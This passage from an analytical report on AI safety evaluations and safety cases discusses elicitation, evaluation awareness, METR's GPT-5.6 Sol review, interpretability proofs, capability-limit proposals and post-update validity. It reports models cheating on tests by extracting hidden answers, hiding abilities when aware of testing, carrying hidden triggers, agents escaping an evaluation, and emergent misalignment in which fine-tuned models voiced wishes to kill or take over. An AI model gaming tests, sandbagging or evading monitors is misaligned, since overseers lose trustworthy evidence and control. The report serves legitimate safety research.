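A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack is more likely to succeed against a dangerous model than against a safe one. Kaur gives an invented example of a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure of that campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts on a passive benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both, its failure would be no evidence either way. Readers therefore can't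 judge the strength of the evidence from a failed attack by its success rate on one model. Testers would need to try the attack on models they already know to be dangerous or safe, and for the worst harms they may have no such models.

Elicitation methods also become outdated. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that questions chosen because they worked well at bringing out one model's ability to tell tests from real use could perform near chance on another model. A developer who reused last year's prompts to look for hacking skills would run the same risk, and might report that the model lacked a skill when the prompts had failed to bring it out.

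A result from weak elicitation can still support a claim that describes the elicitation effort. For example, evaluators could replace "the model cannot plan this attack" with "the model did not plan this attack in 50 attempts by two specialists, using these tools and no fine-tuning". The narrower claim stays true even if someone later gets the model to plan the attack, but it is enough for a safety decision only if the likely attackers have no better methods.

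### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is in a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave well because someone is watching, deliberately underperform to hide an ability, or misbehave because it believes nothing in the test is real.

*EvalDetectBench* measures how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them 746 records of both and asking which is which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

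Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental run. *EvalDetectBench*, by Li and colleagues, recounts that Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a rise from 20% to 80% during training. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Both show that awareness can grow during training, so a developer who measured it early would not know its level in the finished model.

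Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, since it can recognise one without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal activity. In every model, the internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did contain one. A developer who finds no mention of testing in a model's reasoning has therefore not shown that the model is unaware of being tested.

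Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were in a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments that directly altered models' internal signal of this awareness and changed how often they complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. These results are compatible if recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, as another study cited in the second paper found. A high awareness score would then be a reason to check whether behaviour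 changes, but wouldn't by itself show that the test was worthless.

If behaviour does change, every session that the model takes for real use would belong to the untested share, w, in the formula for deployment. That share could be close to 1, and the upper bound on the failure rate would then be too, however many clean trials the developer had run. A propensity claim would cover only how the model behaves when it thinks it is in a test. An inability claim would need a further argument that the model was trying. A demonstrated capability would still stand, unless the model had cheated.

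Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 document from Anthropic, report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### METR's three time horizons

Cheating complicated METR's (2026) June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often exploited faults in the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

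The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

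Neither of the other two estimates falls inside the interval for the standard method. That doesn't make the interval wrong, because it covers a narrower kind of uncertainty. As METR (2026) explained when it updated its task suite in January, its intervals describe how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. They don't cover the choice of what counts as success, which is a question of construct validity. Extracting the answer is a failure if the construct is skill at software engineering, but it is evidence of a dangerous skill for someone worried about what an agent might do on a company's network.

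METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. A reader can conclude that the model cheated often on these tasks with this scaffold, and that METR could not reliably measure its time horizon. The result does not establish that the horizon is below 40 hours or that it reaches 270 hours. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate also partly reflects the test setup.

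METR based its conclusion about risk on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This conclusion is plausible, but it is an informed judgement and lacks the precision of a time horizon. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. It said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should still not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

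METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and might therefore detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. On this view, a clean record from a more capable model would not be enough to support a claim about how it tends to behave, and METR says that settling the matter would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

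### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many biosecurity experts worry that an AI model will help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Most tests of this risk use written questions, on which models now outperform experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the risk more directly by having 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 novices access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The participants worked on tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

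Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a success rate about three quarters lower with AI, or one more than two and a half times as high.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

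Other results suggested a benefit from AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

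The trial paper concludes that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. This accurately describes what happened in the laboratory, but goes a little too far as a claim about what the models could do for novices in general. The main comparison does not rule out an increase of two and a half times, which would be substantial. The pooled estimate makes effects above that size unlikely for an average task, but is weaker evidence against smaller ones.

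The trial's design sets further limits, most of which the authors state. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the separate tasks into one continuous project. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have got better help. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute, not how well a product's safeguards would work. Claude Opus 4.1 became available only four days before the trial ended. The authors warn against using the trial as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

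A safety case could cite the trial to claim that, over eight weeks in a supplied laboratory, access to mid-2025 models did not detectably raise the share of briefly trained novices who completed three core tasks, though the trial was too small to exclude a doubling. The trial also gives a reason to doubt that high scores on written biology tests translate directly into success in the laboratory. It does not support the claim that a model released in late 2026 can't help a novice, or that any model, including those in the trial, can't help an expert.

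## What does a claim to understand a model commit its author to?

A developer cannot test every case, so it may offer its understanding of the model as another reason for confidence. This can mean that researchers know how the model's internal workings produce its behaviour, or that the people who decide whether to train or release the model understand the argument for its safety. Either claim can be true without the other. RobotCorp's manager could follow an argument that relies on physical limits built into the robots, even if nobody knew how the coding agent worked inside. A research team could explain part of a model in detail while the board that approves its release has read only a summary.

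### Evaluating the developer instead of the model

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (March 2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed making understanding a safety standard. Evaluators would examine how well a developer understands what sort of model it has produced and why training produced it. They would still test the model's behaviour, and they would demand more understanding as its capabilities grew.

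He was worried about models that deceive their testers. An evaluator looking for deception in a finished model has to outwit a capable adversary, which might not be necessary if the training process never produced deception. If regulators adopted behavioural tests as the standard, people could come to equate passing them with being safe, and companies would have little reason to do anything harder.

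Hubinger did not extend this objection to capability tests. When testers fine-tune a model on a task, training rewards every improvement, so a model could hide an ability only by resisting the training. But a model that only pretends to have good aims already scores well, so training does not push it to stop pretending. Behavioural tests could therefore support a claim that a model is unable to do something, but they could not by themselves support a claim about what it tends to do.

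He acknowledged that nobody knows how a developer would prove that it understands a model. He wanted a standard that did not prescribe a method, so a developer could argue from the training process instead of from interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. (Four months later, in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he described the evaluations he had in mind as "mechanistic", which seems narrower.) The standard also had to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and he was not sure anyone had yet understood a model that well. The post and his later comments on it consider several possible tests.

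| Test | What the developer would have to do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Show that the model behaves the same when researchers scramble the parts that an explanation calls irrelevant | The explanation "every part is relevant" always passes |
| Auditing game | Use interpretability tools to tell many different models apart | Measures the tools, not the understanding of one model |
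| Prediction | Forecast how the model will behave on new kinds of task | The developer could train a similar model and watch what it does |
| Removing data | Correct a fault only by taking examples out of the training data | Retraining a frontier model costs too much |
| Explaining failures | Explain every past failure after it occurs | Too late for a failure from which nobody can recover |

OpenAI has since made a claim of the kind Hubinger wanted evaluators to examine. It asked Apollo Research to assess four claims, one of which is that training did not give its models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. That claim commits OpenAI to an account of what its training rewarded. Apollo could refute it by finding training tasks that rewarded subversion, without examining any model's internals.

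### What an interpretability result has to state

Researchers who look inside a model often report that they have found the part responsible for some behaviour. For this to serve as safety evidence, they have to state which behaviour they explained, on which inputs, how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, and what they know about the rest.

Heidari and colleagues found that models' internal activity can be used to distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. This finding covers only the models and conversations they used, and it describes information inside the models, not what the models do with it. Experiments that alter such a signal provide stronger evidence, because a resulting change in behaviour shows that the signal has some effect, but they do not show what else affects that behaviour.

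Researchers can put a number on the share of behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Loss is a measure of a model's prediction error. Let L_M be the average loss of the intact model and L_0 the loss after researchers scramble all the relevant internal activity. Let L_E be the loss when they scramble only what the explanation calls irrelevant. The share recovered is then

(L_0 − L_E) / (L_0 − L_M).

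If L_0 is 5, L_M is 2 and L_E is 2.3, the explanation recovers 2.7 out of 3, or 90%.

An explanation can recover a high share of the loss and still miss the behaviour that matters most for safety. Suppose the model has a hidden trigger that appears in one input in a million, and that ignoring the trigger adds 10 to the loss on that input. The average loss rises by only 0.00001. An explanation that missed the trigger could still recover 99.99% of the loss in this example, because the remaining 0.01% is 0.0003, thirty times what the trigger contributes. A developer who reports the 99.99% therefore has to add that it is an average and that the remainder could contain a rare, dangerous behaviour.

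Hubinger made the same point in a comment on his own proposal. An explanation that holds on average over a narrow set of inputs gives the evaluator little more than behavioural tests do, so he wanted worst-case guarantees. A reply described experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that addressed part of the problem. Redwood penalised large explanations, which discourages claiming that every part is relevant. It also let an adversary put back parts classed as unimportant, and rejected the explanation if this changed the model's predictions much.

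### Compact proofs

A stricter approach requires an explanation to yield a mathematical proof about the model's performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this approach on very small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each had one layer and a single task, picking the largest number in a list.

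*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out the general method. Take a model with weights θ, a distribution of inputs D and an explanation E. Researchers write a program called a verifier, V(θ, E), which returns a number B together with a proof that

accuracy of the model on D ≥ B.

A poor explanation makes B uselessly low or the proof very long, but it cannot make this statement false. Researchers therefore judge an explanation by how close B is to the true accuracy (its tightness) and by how much computation the proof needs.

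These aims conflict. Suppose each list contains four numbers, each with 64 possible values. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such lists, and running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. At the other extreme, a researcher who computes nothing can still prove that the accuracy is at least zero.

An explanation lets one calculation cover many lists. Suppose that, according to the explanation, the model's answer depends almost entirely on the largest number and the runner-up. There are only 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 such pairs, counting ties. For each pair, the researcher calculates a, the smallest margin by which the explained mechanism favours the right answer, and r, the most that everything else in the model could reduce that margin. If a > r, the model is right on every list with that pair. B is the share of lists, weighted by D, for which this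 inequality holds.

| Proof | Calculations in this example | Bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 16,777,216 | Exact |
| Group lists by largest number and runner-up | 2,080 | Lower, because r assumes the worst for each group |
| Compute nothing | 0 | Zero |

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model makes proofs more efficient. They also found that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade how faithful an explanation was. Their approach deals with an explanation that defeats causal scrubbing, namely that every part of the model is relevant. A researcher who says only this has no basis for grouping the lists, and has to run the model on all 16,777,216 of them.

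The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. Each part of a model deviates slightly from any explanation of the model, in ways that follow no pattern. A proof has to assume that all the deviations push towards the wrong answer. With 100 parts that each deviate by up to r₀, the worst case is 100r₀. If the deviations were independent and as likely to help as to hurt, the total would typically be no more than about √100 × r₀ = 10r₀. This gap widens as the model gains parts, so a proof may fail to establish that a model succeeds even when it almost always does.

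The paper suggests replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees for the typical case. That may be the only way to get guarantees for larger models, but a typical-case guarantee could miss the rare trigger that worried Hubinger. The experiments also used models far simpler than frontier models, without two standard components of language models. Even then, the researchers could not substantially shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the model copies from its input to its output. Checking every possible input would not be feasible for a large model either, because a model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

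A successful proof would cover inputs nobody had run, so the developer would no longer have to infer from a sample. But it would apply only to D, and real users may send something else. A proof that the model is right on 99.99% of inputs would also allow any behaviour on the other 0.01%. Finally, a proof needs an exact definition of correct behaviour, which exists for finding the largest number in a list, but nobody has a definition of "harmful advice" that a verifier could use.

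### Do the decision-makers understand the safety case?

Barrett and colleagues designed their RobotCorp trial mainly to examine the other kind of understanding. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. It is weaker evidence now that companies work under more time pressure and an AI model can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

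The philosopher Catherine Elgin defines understanding a subject as committing oneself to a comprehensive, connected body of information that is grounded in fact, is responsive to evidence, and can be used to draw further conclusions. A manager who has read a safety case but can only repeat its conclusion does not yet meet the last condition.

The method asks the decision-maker to show an understanding of four things:

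- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence.
- **The system in its context:** what the safety case covers, and what it relies on but does not vouch for.
- **The decision:** its purpose, and what follows if it is wrong.
- **The choice of that decision over others:** RobotCorp could also make its programmers more productive by training them or by buying tools that don't use AI.

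A manager could understand the first three perfectly and still answer the wrong question, so Barrett and colleagues count the rest only once the manager has passed the fourth.

For each of the four, the manager has to demonstrate five abilities. The team wrote these tests for the safety justification:

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Reason | Reconstruct why the team withdrew its original assumption about oversight, and why five new controls can replace it |
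| Explain | Summarise the oversight argument, without help, for someone who has never seen it |
| Predict | Say which claims would weaken if the model changed during deployment |
| Challenge | Find an error that somebody has planted in the safety case |
| Revise | Not yet developed |

No manager can reconstruct every argument, so the method allows "warranted deference", in which the manager knows what a part of the case is for and can give good reasons for trusting the people who understand it. The manager has to label each instance so that an auditor can see which parts the manager understands and which they take on trust. In a large company, the chief executive might defer to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a chief executive without the relevant expertise could justify such a chain.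 The chain must at least end with somebody who understands the matter directly. If the safety case depends on how the model works internally and no researcher understands that, there is nobody suitable to defer to.

The manager also keeps a register of what he or she does not understand. Each entry records how well the manager understands the item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. For example, the manager may not know how an evaluation works internally but need only its result. This is called "felicitous ignorance" and requires no action. When the decision does depend on the missing knowledge, as with the 1 in 10,000 target that RobotCorp's draft never derived, the manager has to fill the gap, justify deferring to someone else or decline to decide.

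The method records even vague discomfort with a safety case. A safety case can be coherent because its authors left out awkward facts or drew the system's boundary to exclude them, and a manager may sense this before being able to say what is missing. The method therefore treats the discomfort as a reason to search for such omissions. If the discomfort remains after the search, it becomes a defeater.

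The trial shows that people can write these documents, but nobody took the tests, so there is no evidence yet that they distinguish a manager who understands a safety case from one who has memorised it, or that managers who pass make better decisions. Four team members each covered one of the four things to be understood, so nobody claimed to understand the whole case. It is mildly encouraging that writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their own understanding of a case they had helped to build.

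### Idealisations that are true enough

A demand for understanding cannot require literal truth, because every safety argument simplifies. Elgin calls a useful simplification a "felicitous falsehood", a description that is known to be inaccurate but is true enough for its purpose. Barrett and colleagues distinguish it from an ordinary assumption, which people adopt so that they can proceed and which may turn out to be true. A felicitous falsehood helps *because* it is inaccurate. It leaves out detail that would hide a structure.

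The fixed distribution D, from which all requests to a piece of software supposedly come, can be a useful fiction. No such distribution exists, because users change their habits, but assuming one makes it clear why the same code can fail far more often in one office than in another. The assumption may be true enough for a claim about accidental errors in a tool that people use in a steady way, but not for a claim about attackers, who change their requests until one works.

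Barrett and colleagues tested four candidates, all from Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming:

1. An AI system's stealth is equivalent to human stealth.
2. Oversight works as well on AI systems as on people.
3. Situational awareness consists of exactly three components.
4. A model without stealth and situational awareness is a model that cannot cause unacceptable harm.

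None of the four candidates qualified. The team had already dropped the one about oversight, because it had replaced that part of the argument with controls of its own. The other three lacked enough evidence, and the team recorded them as defeaters.

The search helped find weak points, but no simplification from a frontier safety case passed in the trial. The four candidates therefore don't support the paper's statement that felicitous falsehoods are present at every level of uncertainty. They also came from a branch that the team planned to delete, and the paper reports no comparable candidates from RobotCorp's new controls. An author who wants to defend a simplification as true enough still has to name the decision it serves and show that the omitted detail would not change that decision. The comparison between human and AI stealth failed this test because it leaves out that a model may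 have abilities no employee has, which could change the decision.

### The November 2026 proposals

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable their models become. They would not cross a limit until their ability to "understand and monitor AI behavior" had reached a concrete milestone.

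He would define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the actual tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N).

On OpenAI's internal codebase, the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that these models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

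Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in that range, and models to become more aware of tests and training.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They said the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. They also want limits on how far AI surpasses people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman wrote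 on X that monitorability and alignment would constrain progress in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Neither text says where the first limit should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It contrasts their plan with one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published hours earlier. Amodei's plan would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release.

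Perplexity also measures only part of what a limit would have to restrain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although almost three years of progress separate them, most of it from later training and from models that reason step by step. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and would use other measurements as well. He also concedes that companies test on different data, and Microsoft's AI chief has said that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far models surpass people, but a model's perplexity doesn't measure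 that unless someone also measures people.

### What claim would satisfy the condition?

Pachocki's only example of a milestone is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A company could meet this milestone by building a new tool that missed half of all attempts at misbehaviour. The milestone requires the company to build something but sets no standard for how well it works, a fault that Buhl and colleagues identified in objectives that describe a developer's process.

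A usable claim about monitorability would identify the checkpoint and scaffold and list the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor should catch. It would state that the monitor detects at least a share *s* of attempts within a time *t*, while raising false alarms on no more than a share *f* of ordinary tasks. Without the limit on false alarms, a monitor could meet the detection target by flagging everything. The claim should hold even if the model has information about the monitor.

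Testers could refute such a claim by planting misbehaviour and counting what the monitor misses. If the monitor caught all of 299 independent attempts, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind, but a model's own attempts might look quite different from the planted ones. Companies would also have to gather much of the evidence on models below the limit and apply it to a more capable model above the limit, where Pachocki expects existing methods to get worse.

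This would be a safeguard claim. A monitor can work without anyone knowing why a model misbehaves. If the word "understand" in Pachocki's proposal is to add anything, developers have to commit to more than detection. For instance, before each training run they could publish a forecast of the new capabilities and the kinds of misbehaviour they expect, and let outsiders compare it with the finished model. A developer could not claim that sort of understanding for the range between 0.70 and 0.68 if its chief scientist does not know which capabilities will appear there. Repeated bad forecasts would be strong evidence against understanding, but good forecasts would not prove it, given Hubinger's objection that a developer can predict one model by watching a similar one.

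The most demanding way to satisfy the condition would be to claim that researchers understand the model's internal workings. No company could produce worst-case proofs like those of Gross and colleagues for a frontier model with present methods, so if the milestone required them, the limit would amount to an indefinite halt. Every company could meet the milestone at once if it accepted any published interpretability result. The companies would have to agree on which behaviours researchers must explain and how large an unexplained remainder is acceptable, and neither OpenAI text sets these terms.

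The register that Barrett and colleagues designed offers a more modest test. A company about to cross a limit could list what it does not understand about the new model and state whether its decision depends on each item. It might argue that the model's inner workings don't matter because the company's containment would hold whatever the model tried. That argument needs strong evidence, because OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation in July 2026. Without that evidence, the decision depends on the gap in understanding, and under Barrett and colleagues' rules the company should not go ahead. They also suggest that knowing we can't understand a very advanced system may itself be useful.

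### Is behavioural evidence enough?

Some people would drop the demand for understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and were right to rely on its effects on patients. Similarly, we let pilots fly without examining their neurons. Researchers can also observe AI models far more thoroughly than they can observe people, by running copies of the same model through many variations of a situation. *Giving AIs safe motivations* stresses how powerful a serious behavioural science of AI could be, especially if AI systems did much of the research.

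Current methods strengthen this objection. The strictest form of understanding works on models that find the largest number in a list, while behavioural tests already influence decisions about frontier models. Even Hubinger thinks behavioural tests will probably be enough for claims about capability. RobotCorp's proposed checks on code are also designed to work without insight into the agent, since they examine the code and not the agent's reasons for writing it.

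The usual reply is that tests do not show how a model behaves outside them. A model may act differently because it is being tested, whereas aspirin does not act differently because it is in a clinical trial. Hubinger refers to "RSA-2048-style problems", named after a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A model could behave perfectly until it saw the number's two prime factors, and then do something harmful. Testers could not write the prompt that triggers this, because they don't know the factors. A more realistic trigger would be convincing evidence that the model was no longer in a test. Running more of the usual tests would not help in either case.

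This reply is strong against a propensity claim that covers all future situations, but weaker against one that stays within tested conditions and relies on controls for everything else. It also applies to much of the work offered as understanding, because an explanation checked only on ordinary inputs could miss the same trigger.

A developer who claims that good behaviour will continue beyond the tests has to give a reason, but that reason need not come from examining the model's weights. *Giving AIs safe motivations* includes the option of building more transparent agents out of opaque components, so that people can follow what passes between the components. A developer might also argue that its model will refuse to help with weapons in unfamiliar situations because training rewarded refusal across a very wide range of situations. Critics could then check the training records for tasks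 that rewarded helping, or train a small model in the same way and look for a situation in which it helps with weapons.

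## Which claims survive a change to the model?

Test results and findings about a model's internals describe the system as it was when somebody examined it, but developers keep changing their systems. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under one product name, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that a company building on someone else's model may get no notice of such updates, so it can't freeze the configuration it tested.

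Some changes alter the weights, as when a developer moves the product to a new checkpoint or a successor model, or a customer trains the model further on new data. An engineer can also change the system without altering the weights, by adding tools, rewriting the scaffold, allowing the model more computation for each answer, or editing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request).

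The table shows how each of these changes affects the claims a developer might have made beforehand. "Holds" means the old evidence still supports the same claim about the changed system. "Check" means it probably does, but a short test should confirm this. "Reopen" means the claim needs substantial new evidence. The entries are rules of thumb, and most have exceptions.

| Change | Demonstrated capability | Inability | Propensity | Safeguard | Internal mechanism | Developer's process |
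|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Check | Reopen | Reopen | Check | Check | Check |
| Further training | Check | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |
| New scaffold or tools | Holds | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen | Check | Holds |
| More computation per answer | Holds | Reopen | Check | Check | Check | Holds |
| Changed system prompt | Holds | Check | Reopen | Check | Check | Holds |
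| Successor model | Check | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |

### Capabilities that testers found or failed to find

A demonstrated capability is the most durable finding. Once a model has completed an attack in a test, it remains true that this checkpoint completed it with those tools and that much computing time. The finding usually also holds if the weights stay the same and something else changes. As before, a model reaches a threshold T if c(e) ≥ T for at least one realistic elicitation e. A new scaffold, a larger computing budget or a new prompt adds elicitations, and people can still use the old ones, so the model still reaches T. The exception is a hosted product from which the company has removed something the capability needed, such as a tool.

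Each new way of running a model is another chance to refute a claim that the model can't do something. AISI gives an example in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each task in its main set of hacking tests, which includes six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt but was unreliable on the sixth, which it solved every time once AISI removed the limit. A claim that GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably do that task would therefore have been false for the same weights with a larger token budget. A changed system prompt is less likely to refute an inability claim, because specialists trying to elicit a capability will normally have tried many prompts already.

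When the weights change, so does c, and neither finding carries over to the new version. Training for one skill can weaken another. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on the tests for the High level of biological capability, although OpenAI still placed the model at High. But inability claims are more likely to fail than capability claims, because developers train models mainly to make them more capable. Inability claims also take more work to re-establish, since they require repeating the whole round of elicitation, whereas a single success is enough to show that the new version has a capability.

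### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The earlier checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That checkpoint never completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

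Ten runs each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at "The Last Ones". The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty runs, a gap at least as wide as the observed one would appear about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Comparing the number of steps completed in each run would use the data better than counting only complete attacks.

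"Cooling Tower" is more informative, because a single completion showed that the newer checkpoint could do it. The earlier checkpoint's failure doesn't establish that it lacked the ability. If AISI also gave that checkpoint ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. AISI also warned against reading the earlier failure as weakness at attacking industrial systems, since the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range.

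AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. For a safety claim, the shared product name matters more than the uncertainty about whether the checkpoint really improved. A customer who read the first report and concluded that "Mythos Preview" could not complete "Cooling Tower" would have been wrong about the newer checkpoint, which had the same name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes similar confusion in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Its data included an "early" internal checkpoint and the much stronger April version that Project Glasswing participants received. Epoch AI thinks this may help explain why some people saw no notable advantage over GPT-5.5.

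### Narrow training, broad changes in behaviour

Further training is more likely to invalidate propensity claims than any other kind of safety claim. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

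The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widely the behaviour had spread, and it is still high for a model trained only to write bad code.

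Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers, and tested it on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious or illegal suggestions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Wrong answers in every area produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when the automated grader rewarded wrong answers.

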